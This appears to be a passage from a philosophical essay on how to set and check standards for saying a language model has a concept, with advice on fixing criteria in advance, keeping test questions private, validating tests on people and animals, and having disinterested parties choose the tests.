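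As a safeguard, researchers can fix the standard before testing a model by writing down which tasks they will use, what score counts as a pass, what they will conclude from a failure, and which discoveries would lead them to withdraw a positive verdict. They should also say whether the standard is meant as a necessary condition, a sufficient condition or good grounds for attributing the concept. Otherwise, a critic may treat failure to meet a sufficient condition as failure to meet a necessary one. Researchers may also need to publish the rules but keep the questions private, so that the questions don't end up in later models' training data.

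A standard fixed in advance can still be a bad one. If researchers find that novices pass a test by looking at the photographs, they shouldn't keep using it unchanged, and they can revise it between studies. They then have to try the revised version on new material, because it will naturally fit the results that prompted the revision. If they changed their test of *haiku* after seeing how a model handled twenty poems, they should test the change on other poems, and preferably on other concepts and a separately trained model.

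A second safeguard is to check a standard on people and animals before relying on what it implies about machines. If most adults who plainly have a concept fail the test, failing it is little evidence that a model lacks the concept. The study of potemkin understanding lacked this check. The test should also be given to people who lack the concept, because if they can pass, a model may be able to pass in the same way. Such people are harder to find, so researchers may have to use an obscure concept, such as that of a distributor, or invent one.

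These checks can expose a standard that gives the wrong answer about cases we are sure of, but they can't directly give us the error rates for models. A test that separates mechanics from novices may not separate models with the concept from models without it, since models have been trained on far more text about engines than either group has read. The checks also make it harder to lower a standard for the sake of one system. A researcher who credits a model with a concept because of some ability has to say the same about any child, pigeon or machine with that ability, or explain the difference.

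It also matters who chooses the standards. Stokhof discusses *conceptual engineering*, a movement in philosophy that tries to design better concepts as well as analyse existing ones. He asks who has the authority to say which concepts are better, and how anyone would get other people to adopt them. This becomes a practical question when a company develops a model, devises a test of its concepts and reports that it passed. It would be better if someone with nothing to gain from the result had chosen the test beforehand, even though the company may have good reasons for its choice and may know more about the model than anyone else.

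It is hard to find a test that people, animals and models can all take, because animals can't answer questions in words and text-only models can't do physical tasks. The concept of *sameness* is easier to test across all three than most. The honeybees that transferred a matching rule from colours to smells have in effect taken such a test, and similar tasks would be easy to devise for toddlers and language models. Suppose a researcher decides beforehand that transferring the rule to a new kind of material is enough for having the concept. If a model then passes, she should credit both the model and the bees. If she is reluctant to credit the bees, she has a reason to doubt her standard that doesn't depend on her hopes or fears about the model.
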